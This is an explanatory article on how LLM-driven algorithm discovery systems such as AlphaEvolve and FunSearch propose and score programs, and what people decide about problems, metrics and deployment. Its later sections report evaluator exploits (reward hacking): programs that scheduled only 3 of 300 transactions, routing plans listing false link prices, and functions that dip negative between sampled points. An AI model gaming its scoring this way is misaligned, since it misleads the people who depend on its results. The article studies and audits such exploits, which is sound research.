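# Human judgement in evaluating, verifying and deploying automatically discovered algorithms

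## How does a program discover an algorithm, and where do people decide?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list or assigning jobs to machines. People invented nearly all the algorithms now in use. Researchers have tried to automate part of that work since the early 1990s, and large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code and can write both, have made the attempt successful. An *algorithm discovery system* is software that proposes many programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Such systems have improved on records in mathematics and produced better code for data centres and chips. People still set the problem, and in most systems they write the code that does the scoring. When a search ends, people decide whether the result is real and whether to use it.

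### The search loop

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a system from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. Before the loop begins, a person supplies a starting program and marks the passages that the system may change. The program has to run, but it can be as crude as functions that return a constant. The person also supplies an *evaluator*, the code that runs a program and returns one or more scores. Each quantity that the evaluator measures, such as running time or cost, is a *metric*.

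1. The system draws one program from its database as a parent, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, and whatever instructions and background the person has written.
3. A language model answers with an edit: a passage of the parent's code and the passage that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edit. The new program is a *candidate*.
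5. The evaluator runs the candidate, and the system stores the program with its scores.

A search may repeat this loop thousands of times. The database has to hold more than the best program so far, because a search that edits only that program soon reaches a point where no small change helps. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, therefore splits its programs into separate populations, called islands. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a good program on a surviving island. AlphaEvolve combines islands with a second method for keeping the programs varied.

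In mathematical terms this is a search for a maximum. Let P be the set of all programs the system could write and h(p) the score of program p. The search looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} h(p),$$

which is also how Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, writes it, with V in place of h. Nothing guarantees that the loop reaches p*. It returns the best candidate it happened to try. And apart from the text in the prompt, h is the only channel through which the person's purpose enters the search. If h rewards something slightly different from the purpose, the search will climb towards the something different, and the extreme case is an *evaluator exploit* (or reward hacking), a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task.

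### Two rounds of a small search

One example problem is to draw as many links as possible between ten points without making a triangle, meaning three points that all link to one another. Mathematicians call such a drawing a graph and its links edges. A short evaluator runs the candidate to get a graph, checks all 120 triples of points, and returns the number of edges if none forms a triangle. Otherwise it rejects the graph, for instance by returning minus infinity.

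With the points numbered 0 to 9 around a circle, the starting program links each point to the next. That makes a ring with 10 edges and no triangle, so h = 10.

In round one, the prompt contains this program and its score. Suppose the model returns two edits. The first adds an edge from every point to the point two places on. The resulting graph has 20 edges, but points 0, 1 and 2 form a triangle, so the evaluator rejects it. The second edit instead adds an edge from every point to the point three places on. This graph also has 20 edges but no triangles, so the candidate enters the database with h = 20.

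In round two the prompt contains the programs that scored 10 and 20. An edit that also links each point to the one four places on fails, because 0, 1 and 4 now form a triangle. A second edit replaces the list of distances with a rule that links two points whenever the distance between them is odd. Every even-numbered point then links to every odd-numbered point. Any three points include two that are both even or both odd, and those two are not linked, so there are no triangles. The score is 25. Willem Mantel proved in 1907 that no triangle-free graph on ten points can have more edges, but the evaluator does not include this theorem, and the loop would keep generating edits until somebody stopped it.

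The winning rule fits on one line and works for any even number of points, which hints at why the search runs over programs instead of adding and removing edges directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) discusses a harder version with 50 points, where the graph must contain no triangles or cycles of length four. The best graph has a short description in code, but the many mediocre graphs on which an edge-by-edge search gets stuck may not, so a search over short programs tends to avoid them.

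Calling a language model takes far more computation than flipping an edge, however. Georgiev and colleagues mostly deal with this by evolving programs that search for a good object. Each program is a *heuristic*, a rule that usually gives good answers without guaranteeing the best one. It runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best object it finds. In another mode, they score a program over many problem sizes at once, to favour a pattern that holds for all of them. Both modes can address the same mathematical problem, but they use a different h, and the first produces a single record-breaking object while the second produces a formula.

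Mathematicians seriously study problems closely related to the toy problem. The Ramsey number R(3,13), for example, is the smallest number of points for which every graph contains either a triangle or 13 points with no links among them. Nobody knows its value, but AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 60 to 61. Znews' *Google gây sốc* lists this as one of five such records.

### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

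The loop is older than language models. In genetic programming, which John Koza made widely known in the early 1990s, a computer starts with a population of programs, changes and recombines them at random, and keeps those that score best. Most random changes break the code, and researchers had to tune the kinds of change by hand. A language model suggests edits that at least look like ones a programmer might try.

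Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch in December. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues let only a very small part of the program evolve. One of their problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. People wrote a skeleton that adds points one at a time and skips any point that would break this rule. The language model rewrote only the function that ranks the points, which initially ranked them all equally. With around a million samples from the model, the search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496.

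AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues tabulate how it differs from FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | a single function | an entire code file |
| Program length | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
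| Model samples | millions | thousands |
| Metrics | one | several at once |

The longer evaluations matter most for practical work, since h can now include training a machine-learning model or running a large simulation. To save computing time, AlphaEvolve can use an *evaluation cascade*, which tests candidates in stages, starting with the quickest tests, and passes only the successful ones to the next stage. Other groups have since released open-source systems with the same basic design, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Customers write the evaluation function and run it on their own machines, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

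*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) examines how much of the success comes from feedback and how much from the model's knowledge of code, using a small controlled comparison on matrices that stand in for derivatives in physical simulations. When prompts included full scores, an external checker accepted 66 of 120 programs (55.0%), compared with 13.3% for uniform random search. A language model without the archive of earlier programs reached 16.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from random search. The feedback loop therefore improved results, at least on this task. But a search built on an expert's prior knowledge of good constructions reached 50.0%, so the paper does not claim that the model beats experts.

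### Three kinds of evaluator

Everything rests on h, and evaluators differ a good deal in what a high score proves.

Some evaluators perform an **exact check**. The triangle test inspects every triple of vertices, so a graph that passes has no triangles. Errors can still occur if the checking code has a bug or tests the wrong property, or if the check only looks exact. Georgiev and colleagues had evaluators that tested whether a function was positive by sampling it at separate points, and the search found ways to exploit the gaps between those points.

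The strictest exact check is *formal verification*, a machine-checked proof that a program or theorem meets its *specification*, the precise statement of what a correct program must do. Google researchers relied on it in November 2026 for a search over quantum algorithms. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports that the search cut the estimated resources for one routine, the arcsine, by a factor of 290, and that the proof checker Lean confirmed that each program did its stated task within its declared resources. The team had little choice, because neither ordinary computers nor today's small quantum processors can test the circuits, as Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) explains. In most of these tasks, resources are measured by multiplying the number of error-protected quantum bits by the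 number of times the program uses one demanding operation. The proofs cover that count, but not how well it predicts the resources needed on a machine that nobody has built yet. Li uses the term "formalization-to-world drift" for the general mistake of extending a checked result to matters that the formal statement leaves out.

Other evaluators **measure performance on sample cases or in a simulator**. FunSearch's work on bin packing is typical. Items of different sizes arrive one by one, and a heuristic must immediately put each into a bin while using as few bins as possible. No evaluator can try every possible sequence of items, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues scored candidates on a set of generated sequences. They then ran a *held-out test*, which uses cases that the search never used for scoring. They compared the discovered heuristic with a *baseline*, an existing method called "best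 fit" that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. On the first of four public test sets, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the discovered heuristic used 5.30% more. On the fourth set, which had the most items, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%.

A measurement like this can mislead even when the code has no bugs. The sample may not resemble real use, the candidate may fit quirks of the sample, and a simulator may omit conditions that cause problems in practice. Scores can also vary from run to run. *POLCA* (2026) points out that OpenEvolve and similar systems typically score a program only once, so a candidate that scores well by chance keeps that score. POLCA scores the leading programs again to correct for this.

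The remaining kind of evaluator is the **opinion** of a person or a model. It is useful for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as code. AlphaEvolve, for example, can have a language model grade how simple a program is, then add the grade to the scores or discard candidates that fall short. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a system that evolves control programs, a model writes several scoring programs, and a majority vote among repeated model judgements selects the one to use.

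A judge can prefer a candidate that looks right to one that is right, and can grade the same candidate differently each time. Voting reduces the inconsistency but does little about a bias that all the votes share. Li proposes that an evaluator's strength grows with its independence from the generator, its reliability and its contact with the world, and argues that a model grading model output does poorly on independence. Li's formula is a conceptual guide that no measurements support, but the concern that the two models share blind spots seems sound.

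In practice, evaluators often combine different kinds of checks. POLCA uses VeriBench, a test of translation from Python into Lean. VeriBench compiles the program, runs unit tests on it, asks a model to judge it, and returns a single score between 0 and 1. It is impossible to tell from the score alone how much of it comes from the model's judgement.

### The decisions left to people

People no longer always supply h. For problems where real evaluation takes a lot of resources, *Janus* (2026) has a language model write substitute evaluators that need fewer. It then adjusts these evaluators and keeps or drops them according to real outcomes. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews three other efforts in which the evaluation changes during the search, and finds that each still tests its new evaluators against an outside benchmark, a formal verifier, known correct answers or human judgement. People therefore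 still have to choose the outside standard for testing evaluators, even when they don't write the evaluators themselves.

The decisions come in a rough order, beginning with the choice of **problem**. Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that need manual experiments, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that their method works best when the score shows degrees of improvement, not just success or failure. How people describe the problem also matters. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points such that every point of a finite plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, the search stalled well short of the best known size. It reached that size after they told AlphaEvolve that a set that small was possible, without saying how to build one.

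People next choose the **metric**, which takes thought even when nobody disputes the goal. For a puzzle about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, the obvious score is the number that touch. Georgiev and colleagues did better with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, because it gives credit for near misses. People then pick the **test cases** and decide which ones to hold back from the search.

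Once the search has stopped, people **interpret the result**. They decide whether a surprising score is a discovery or an error, and work out what the code does. What they learn can guide the next search. For a problem related to cap sets, FunSearch evolved a function that raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. While studying the function, the researchers noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They then restricted the search to objects with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

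If people plan to prove the program correct, they must also decide on the **specification**, often before the search starts, as they had to in the quantum work. **Approval for use** comes last. People can't tell from a score who would be harmed if the program failed on a live system, so the person who approves it must also decide how to introduce it. One common way is a *staged rollout*, which applies the change to a small share of the live system first, with a way to undo it.

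## Who decides what counts as a better algorithm?

A search returns the candidate with the highest score, so whoever defines the score has decided much about the winning algorithm before the search begins. Defining the score is difficult, even for people who know the field, when an algorithm has to do two things well at once. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), computer-systems researchers at Berkeley, ran into this difficulty in *Barbarians at the Gate* while working on load balancing, a standard problem in their field.

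### Balance against speed

Some large language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The experts run on different graphics processors. Some experts are used much more than others, so a few processors can be overloaded while the rest are idle. A balancing algorithm copies the most used experts and spreads the copies across the processors. It has to run again whenever the load shifts, so its running time matters too. The Berkeley team measured balance as the average load per processor divided by the load on the busiest one, so a perfect score is 1.

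The team used OpenEvolve, which requires a single number to rank candidates, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) also points out. They averaged balance and running time with equal weights, and write that they "struggled to decide exactly how to weigh" the two.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Three programs each have one score from 0 to 1 for balance and another for speed, and higher is better.

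| Program (invented) | Balance | Speed | Score at weights 0.8/0.2 | Score at weights 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.82** | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | **0.775** |
| C | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.792 | 0.72 |

Let w be the weight on balance and 1 − w the weight on speed. A beats B when

$$0.90w + 0.50(1-w) > 0.80w + 0.75(1-w),$$

which simplifies to w > 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. The programs are the same on both sides of that line. An operator whose load shifts every few seconds has reason to put more weight on speed than one whose load shifts once a day, and the two should pick different programs.

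No weighted average of speed and balance can select Program C, although it is faster than A and better balanced than B. Someone who wants that compromise needs a different kind of rule, such as "take the fastest program with a balance of at least 0.82".

In the real case, the weights mattered less than the team's struggle suggests. The open-source program they started from took 540 milliseconds, an unpublished version from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6, and the evolved program took 3.7. All three reached the same balance of 0.66, so the fastest program wins under any weights that count speed at all. The weights could still have affected the search by determining which candidates it built on.

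Another of the team's problems was to reorder a table before a language model reads it, so that the system can reuse more of its earlier work. The share it can reuse is the hit rate. Their score was

$$0.5 \times \text{hit rate} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + \text{running time}}.$$

In the team's follow-up two months later, *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the weights as 0.95 for hit rate and 0.05 for the running-time fraction, though their text still calls this an equally weighted average. If the running time is in seconds, cutting it from 3 seconds to 1 raises the fraction from 0.25 to 0.50. That gain makes up for losing 25 percentage points of hit rate under equal weights, but only 1.3 points under the new ones. The fraction is also a choice, and it rises by less than 0.01 when the running time falls from 20 milliseconds to 10. Both papers report a roughly threefold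 speed-up with a similar hit rate, so this result doesn't seem to depend on the weights either.

*EvoSpeak* (2025) studied weights more systematically, evolving rules for scheduling factory jobs under the weight pairs 0.2/0.8, 0.5/0.5 and 0.8/0.2. In tests at 0.2/0.8, the EvoSpeak rules evolved under that pair ranked best, but those evolved under the other two pairs often matched or beat competing rules that had used 0.2/0.8 from the start. A good search can apparently make up for somewhat wrong weights, at least on this task.

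Some systems don't fix the weights in advance. They keep the scores separate and retain every program that no other program beats on all of them, a set known as the Pareto frontier. A, B and C would all stay. People still have to choose among these programs, but choosing among existing programs is easier than setting weights for programs that nobody has written yet.

### Constraints, averages and workloads

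Some requirements shouldn't be traded against others. Cloud companies sell spare machines at discounts of 60% to 90% but can take them back at any moment. The Berkeley team searched for a policy that uses these machines for jobs with deadlines. They treated the deadlines as a hard constraint, so a policy that missed one was invalid, however much it saved. If they had instead subtracted a penalty for each late job, the search could have accepted late jobs to save money, which is fine for some jobs but would ruin others.

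A penalty can also work as a constraint if it is large enough. Georgiev and colleagues looked for large sets of whole numbers up to N in which, for any members a and b, ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The size divided by N can't exceed 1 and each violation subtracts 1, so a positive score guarantees a valid set. Invalid sets still get a score, which gives the search something to improve.

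Which algorithm counts as better can depend on the constraints set for the problem. Database transactions conflict when they touch the same data, and running them in a good order reduces waiting. In the original version of this scheduling problem, the scheduler's running time could grow only in proportion to the number of transactions, and it had no exact information in advance about which data each would touch. Cheng and colleagues found that, under those limits, a search using a language model did no better than the best published algorithm, which the model had probably seen in training. When they dropped the limits, the search found a slower scheduler whose schedules took 34% less time to execute. Whether that scheduler is better depends on how much scheduling delay is acceptable for the database.

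People often learn that they need a constraint only when a candidate violates it. In the load-balancing work, one candidate achieved good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then required every expert to have at least one copy.

Most evaluators run a candidate on many cases and combine the results into one score. The cloud policy saved 7% more than the best published one on average, and up to 16.7% more on individual workloads. An average can hide cases where the new policy does worse. If those cases matter, the worst result is a better score than the average.

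In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) searched for methods that rebuild a graph from its "deck", the collection of smaller graphs left by deleting each point in turn, and scored each method by its worst result. The labels on the points carry no information, so shuffling them should not affect whether a method works. Bérczi shuffled the labels in every case five times and kept the lowest of the five scores. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a method that works for four of the five shuffles averages 0.8 but scores 0 under this rule. The final method for one family of graphs rebuilt all 1,420 test cases under all five shuffles. Bérczi says that changing the evaluator changes the meaning of the experiment, whereas changing the evolving code changes the search strategy.

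Somebody also has to choose the test cases. The load-balancing simulator replayed loads from two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of school mathematics problems. The database simulator assumed that every operation takes the same time. A high score in either simulator means that a program is better for traffic like the simulated traffic, and only someone who knows the real traffic can judge how similar the two are. A narrow choice of cases also makes it easier for the search to overfit, or tune a program to those particular cases.

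### Partial credit

A pass/fail score is the same for every failed candidate, however close it came to passing. Until one passes, the score can't guide the search. A graded score avoids this by giving higher scores to candidates that come closer.

The distance-based score for the touching cylinders shows how this works. The puzzle asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another, which makes 21 pairs. Two of them touch exactly when the distance d between their central axes is 2, so Georgiev and colleagues minimised

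$$L = \sum_{i<j} (2 - d_{ij})^2,$$

which is zero only if every pair touches. Suppose an edit moves one pair of axes from 2.3 apart to 2.1 and leaves the others alone. The number of touching pairs stays the same, but L falls by 0.08, so the search keeps the edit and continues in that direction. With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve brought L down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. That isn't a proof, but it is close enough for mathematicians to try known methods of proving that an exact solution lies nearby. With eight cylinders the search got stuck at 0.003, which fits the expectation that eight is impossible. The four mathematicians report that this score also made the search faster than a count of touching pairs, but they give no figures.

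Partial credit can also steer a search towards near misses that lead nowhere. Mathematicians have proved that any 17 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon. Georgiev and colleagues scored sets of points by how many such hexagons they contained, with zero as the goal. AlphaEvolve found a set of 17 points with only one, which looks close to success even though no set of 17 can reach zero.

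Bérczi addressed this risk by keeping partial credit small. The main term in his score measured how well the deck of the rebuilt graph matched the original deck. He added minor terms for the right number of links overall and at each point. He found these essential early on, when hardly any candidate matched the deck. He weighted the main term so heavily that no gain on the minor terms could outweigh an improvement in it.

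Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero, because a program that fails can still lead to a good one. In one of the Berkeley searches for a table-ordering program, a candidate ran past the 600-second limit. An automatic repair step turned it into a version that took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

### Experts, other users and hints

Georgiev and colleagues report that, in their experience, AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" for a subject expert than for another user. This claim deserves weight because they tried 67 problems, but they did not run a controlled experiment that randomly assigned the same problems to experts and non-experts and gave both groups the same time. They also say that they got better at prompting with practice, so some of the apparent benefit of subject expertise may come from familiarity with the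 tool.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how people work with AlphaEvolve, helps explain the pattern. A user may begin with a request such as a new lower bound for the kissing number in 24 dimensions, meaning the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, but requests in that form often don't suit the search. Subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparation usually took at most a few hours per problem. Both estimates can be right if the months were spent learning how to set up problems and the hours applying that skill.

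One success by Georgiev and colleagues shows how an expert can guide the search. The task was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but had not found them after months of trying. Georgiev's team studied the earlier solutions and told AlphaEvolve to expect near-symmetry around two axes that might not cross at the exact centre, with most points near the edge. AlphaEvolve found 112 points within days. There was no matching run without the advice, so it is unclear how much the advice helped.

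Bérczi, a geometer working outside his own field, is a partial counterexample. He used language models to help write his evaluators, yet his searches produced methods that passed every test and suggested new conjectures. He ran about ten searches per problem, improving the test cases and scores between them. His experience suggests that a trained mathematician can make up for missing specialist knowledge by revising the evaluator repeatedly, but it provides little evidence about people with no mathematical training.

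Hints are easier to study than expertise, because the same person can run a search with and without one. The advice that a small Nikodym set was possible, for instance, was enough to get AlphaEvolve to the best known size. The Berkeley results are more mixed:

- **Load balancing.** Progress stopped after 12 rounds. A hint about proportional allocation led the model to Hamilton's method, an 18th-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. The score rose by 28%.
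- **Copying data between clouds.** Progress stopped after 8 rounds. A suggestion that the copies share routes raised the score by 48%, while a run that kept the general prompt made no further progress. In the team's main comparison, however, none of the three systems they tested beat the published human design for this task.
- **Ordering database transactions.** A hint about handling transactions in batches led the search to weaker designs. Without it, the search found a policy that was 30% faster.

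Wrong hints can also come from a language model. ShinkaEvolve, one of the systems in the comparison, periodically prompts one for advice based on the search so far. On the cloud-copying problem, the model recommended reusing connections to save money but did not account for the congestion this causes.

The starting program also acts as a hint. For the cloud jobs with deadlines, the search did better when it started from a simple policy than from the best published one, which seems to have kept it too close to existing ideas. For the table-ordering problem, the published algorithm was the better start, and a varied set of starting programs raised the final score further, from 0.74 to 0.7755. Cheng and colleagues advise people to begin without hints about the method and add them only when progress stops. Most of their runs cost less than $30, so an expert who is unsure of a hint can afford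 to run the search with and without it.

The same paper tested how much detail a search should get about its failures. On the cloud-deadline problem, reporting only the total cost led the search to cut costs by 7.7%. Adding the five worst cases increased the reduction to 13.0%, while a full breakdown of every case gave a reduction of 10.2%.

Software can supply some of this knowledge. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes GeoEvolve, which looks up geographical knowledge in each round based on the current code, so the search doesn't depend only on what a person wrote in the prompt.

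### Learning the metric from people's choices

Both Berkeley papers suggest a way to avoid the weighting problem. The system would show a researcher two solutions, one faster and one fairer, ask which they prefer, and infer the metric from a series of such choices. Both papers list this as future work.

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) gives a mathematical method for a related problem, finding the right metric for programs that sort cases into two groups, such as ill and healthy. A doctor may be unable to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness, but can say which of two such programs is preferable. If the doctor's hidden metric is a weighted sum, each answer narrows the range of possible weights. A later thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), extends the method to more complicated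 metrics and shows that it tolerates some mistaken answers.

Applied to load balancing, the method would estimate how much weight a person gives to balance relative to speed by having them choose between pairs of programs. In the first pair, one program might be 0.10 better on balance and the other 0.10 better on speed. Someone who prefers the first program must put a weight above 0.5 on balance. The next pair would then test whether the weight is above 0.75, for example with a gain of 0.05 in balance against 0.15 in speed. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven consistent answers fix the weight to within 0.01.

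People also seem to find such questions easier. Raters often agree more when they choose between two options than when they grade each on a scale, according to a review of evaluation methods in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). The method would therefore automate the step that the Berkeley team found hard, which was turning a sense of what matters into numbers.

It depends on having informative pairs to show, though. The classification papers can choose such pairs because the achievable combinations of errors are known. A search for algorithms has only the programs it has found so far. In the invented example, a choice between A and B reveals only whether the weight is above or below 0.71. The system could make up pairs of scores to ask about, but then people would be judging numbers instead of programs they can run.

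The assumed form of the metric can also be wrong. An operator may give up a little balance for speed until one processor runs out of memory, and then refuse any further trade, which no fixed weight can describe. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses simulations to show how assuming a weighted sum can produce bias when people's preferences don't follow one.

More answers don't necessarily cure this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies rankings of language models that rest on human choices between pairs. A common way to compute them, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

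$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}.$$

If real preferences don't fit this formula, the ranking can depend on which pairs people were shown, even if their preferences never change and they give unlimited answers. A learned metric could have the same problem, and whoever programmed the choice of questions would then have unintentionally influenced the result.

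Another option, mentioned in the Berkeley papers, is inverse reinforcement learning, in which people supply a few examples of good solutions and the system infers what they have in common. This works only if good examples exist, and people often start a search because they have none.

Asking people about every candidate isn't practical when a search produces thousands. They would have to answer a modest number of questions, and the learned metric would be used to score the other candidates. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) runs a whole search on pairwise choices without any numerical score, but a language model makes the choices.

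In every version, people still have to decide which qualities to measure and show. If the comparison lists only balance and speed, no number of answers will reveal that the operator also needs code the staff can maintain. People also have to set the hard constraints and choose the workloads used to produce the figures. They have to decide whose preferences count, because the company that pays for the processors and the customers who wait for replies may choose differently between A and B.

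## Why do searches exploit mistakes in their own scoring?

People can agree on what a score should measure and still make mistakes in the code that computes it. In ordinary software, a mistake that affects one input in a thousand may go unnoticed for years. But a search runs thousands of programs through its scoring code and keeps the ones that score highest, so if a mistake gives one program far too high a score, the search keeps that program.

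### How a rare flaw takes over

The score of a program p can be written as

$$h(p) = v(p) + e(p),$$

where v(p) is what the program is really worth for the task and e(p) is the evaluator's error. The search has only the sum to go on, so it favours programs with a high e as well as those with a high v. Errors from noise or a lucky choice of test cases tend to be small. An exploit can make e so large that no honest improvement in v can compete with it.

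Suppose one candidate in 2,000 exploits a flaw. Someone who writes 50 programs by hand has about a 2.5% chance of stumbling on it. For 8,000 independent candidates, the chance that at least one exploits the flaw is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{8000} \approx 1 - e^{-4} \approx 0.98,$$

where e is now the constant 2.718. The language model doesn't have to aim at the flaw. A careless edit that leaves out part of the work can be enough.

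After the first exploit appears, the candidates are no longer independent. Suppose the search picks its top-scoring program as the parent half the time, and 80% of edits to that program leave the exploit intact. At least 40% of new candidates then contain the exploit, up from 0.05%. The search uses much of its remaining budget on variations of a program that doesn't do the task.

### Three transactions out of 300

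In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM measured how often searches exploit mistakes in their scoring and how much this distorts results. They examined the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). Each run had 200 candidates.

Three tasks came from the Berkeley team's collection: ordering database transactions, copying data between clouds (Cloudcast), and scheduling requests to language models (PRISM). The other two, both mathematical, were packing circles into a square and placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem). As a baseline, the team used independent sampling, in which the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone, without seeing earlier attempts.

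On the transaction task, AdaEvolve's highest-scoring program scored 21,277, or 5.06 times the baseline, but scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator measured throughput without checking that the schedule included every transaction. The best program that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400.

Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with the exploit as the top-scoring program. With 200 candidates per run, that is roughly one discovery per 8,000 candidates. Searching more raises the risk. A person who ran the search once would have a 2.5% chance of getting the exploit, but one who ran it 40 times and kept the best result would have a chance of about 64%. The exploit also spread within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had its score.

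The IBM team then audited the results by re-running candidates and counting the transactions each one scheduled. They went through each run's candidates in order and tested only those that would beat the best valid score so far, which took about six tests per run instead of 200. They dropped the three runs in which the exploit had filled the top of the archive. AdaEvolve's large lead over the other two methods disappeared, as its advantage over the baseline fell from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's advantage fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs scheduled every transaction.

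The evaluators for the other tasks varied in what they let through:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 3 of 300 scheduled | 3 of 120 | 5.06 fell to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | no data delivered | 2 of 113 | under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | false prices | 2 of 113 | 1.08 fell to 1.05 |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | none, because a filter removed them |
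| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |
| Heilbronn | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |

The false prices in Cloudcast were harder to detect than the missing transactions. A Cloudcast program returns a plan for routing data, which includes details of each network link. The simulator took the price of each link from this plan instead of from the network it had supplied. If a link cost 9 cents per gigabyte and the plan listed it at 1 cent, the simulator charged 1 cent. All the data still arrived, so checking delivery would not reveal the error, and rerunning the program would produce the same false price. Oved and colleagues caught the error only by comparing the network in the plan with the real one.

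### What the search adds at equal cost

The exploit was one of two reasons evolutionary search looked better than it was. The other was that researchers usually give the search and the baseline of independent samples the same number of candidates, even though the search's candidates cost more. Language model providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. A candidate in an evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and method, because the prompt contains the parent program and others from the archive. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, so with equal numbers of candidates the search gets about six times the budget.

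Counting candidates also distorts comparisons between search methods. AdaEvolve used about 1.5 times as many tokens per candidate as OpenEvolve across the five tasks, and up to 1.9 times as many on a single task.

The IBM team repeated the comparison at equal token cost, after removing the exploits from both sides. The figures below are the best score from evolutionary search divided by the best from independent sampling, with the range across the three methods.

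| Task | With GPT-5 mini | With a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, the search won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and method. It had a clear advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, apparently because edits to a good program keep improving it for a long time there. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that simple methods are competitive with code evolution on tasks that include nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

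Given the second column, it is hard to conclude that evolution adds little in general. On Cloudcast, a search that was barely worth running with one model beat sampling by more than 50% with another. The comparison also somewhat favours sampling, because it stops where the independent samples ran out, after about a fifth of the search's logged work. At that point the search was still improving, and sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks. Feedback from earlier programs also made a large difference in the small experiment on matrices for physical simulations. How much evolution adds seems to depend on both the task and the model.

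When the team audited the Gemini runs, all 118 winning transaction programs they checked scheduled every transaction, but three Cloudcast winners used false prices.

### Gaps, a clock and a misplaced absolute value

Skipping work is one way to exploit an evaluator. Another is to misbehave where the evaluator doesn't look, as in the checks for positive functions that Georgiev and colleagues describe. An invented example shows how far this can go. The task is to find a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative, equals 1 at zero, and has the lowest possible average. The evaluator checks the sign at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A candidate returns

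$$f(x) = 1 - 5\sin^2(10\pi x).$$

At each of the eleven points the sine is zero, so f equals 1 and passes. Halfway between them f is −4. Its average is −1.5, although no valid function can have an average below zero. Replacing the 5 with a larger number lowers the average without limit. A finer grid doesn't help much, because a search can find a function that oscillates faster.

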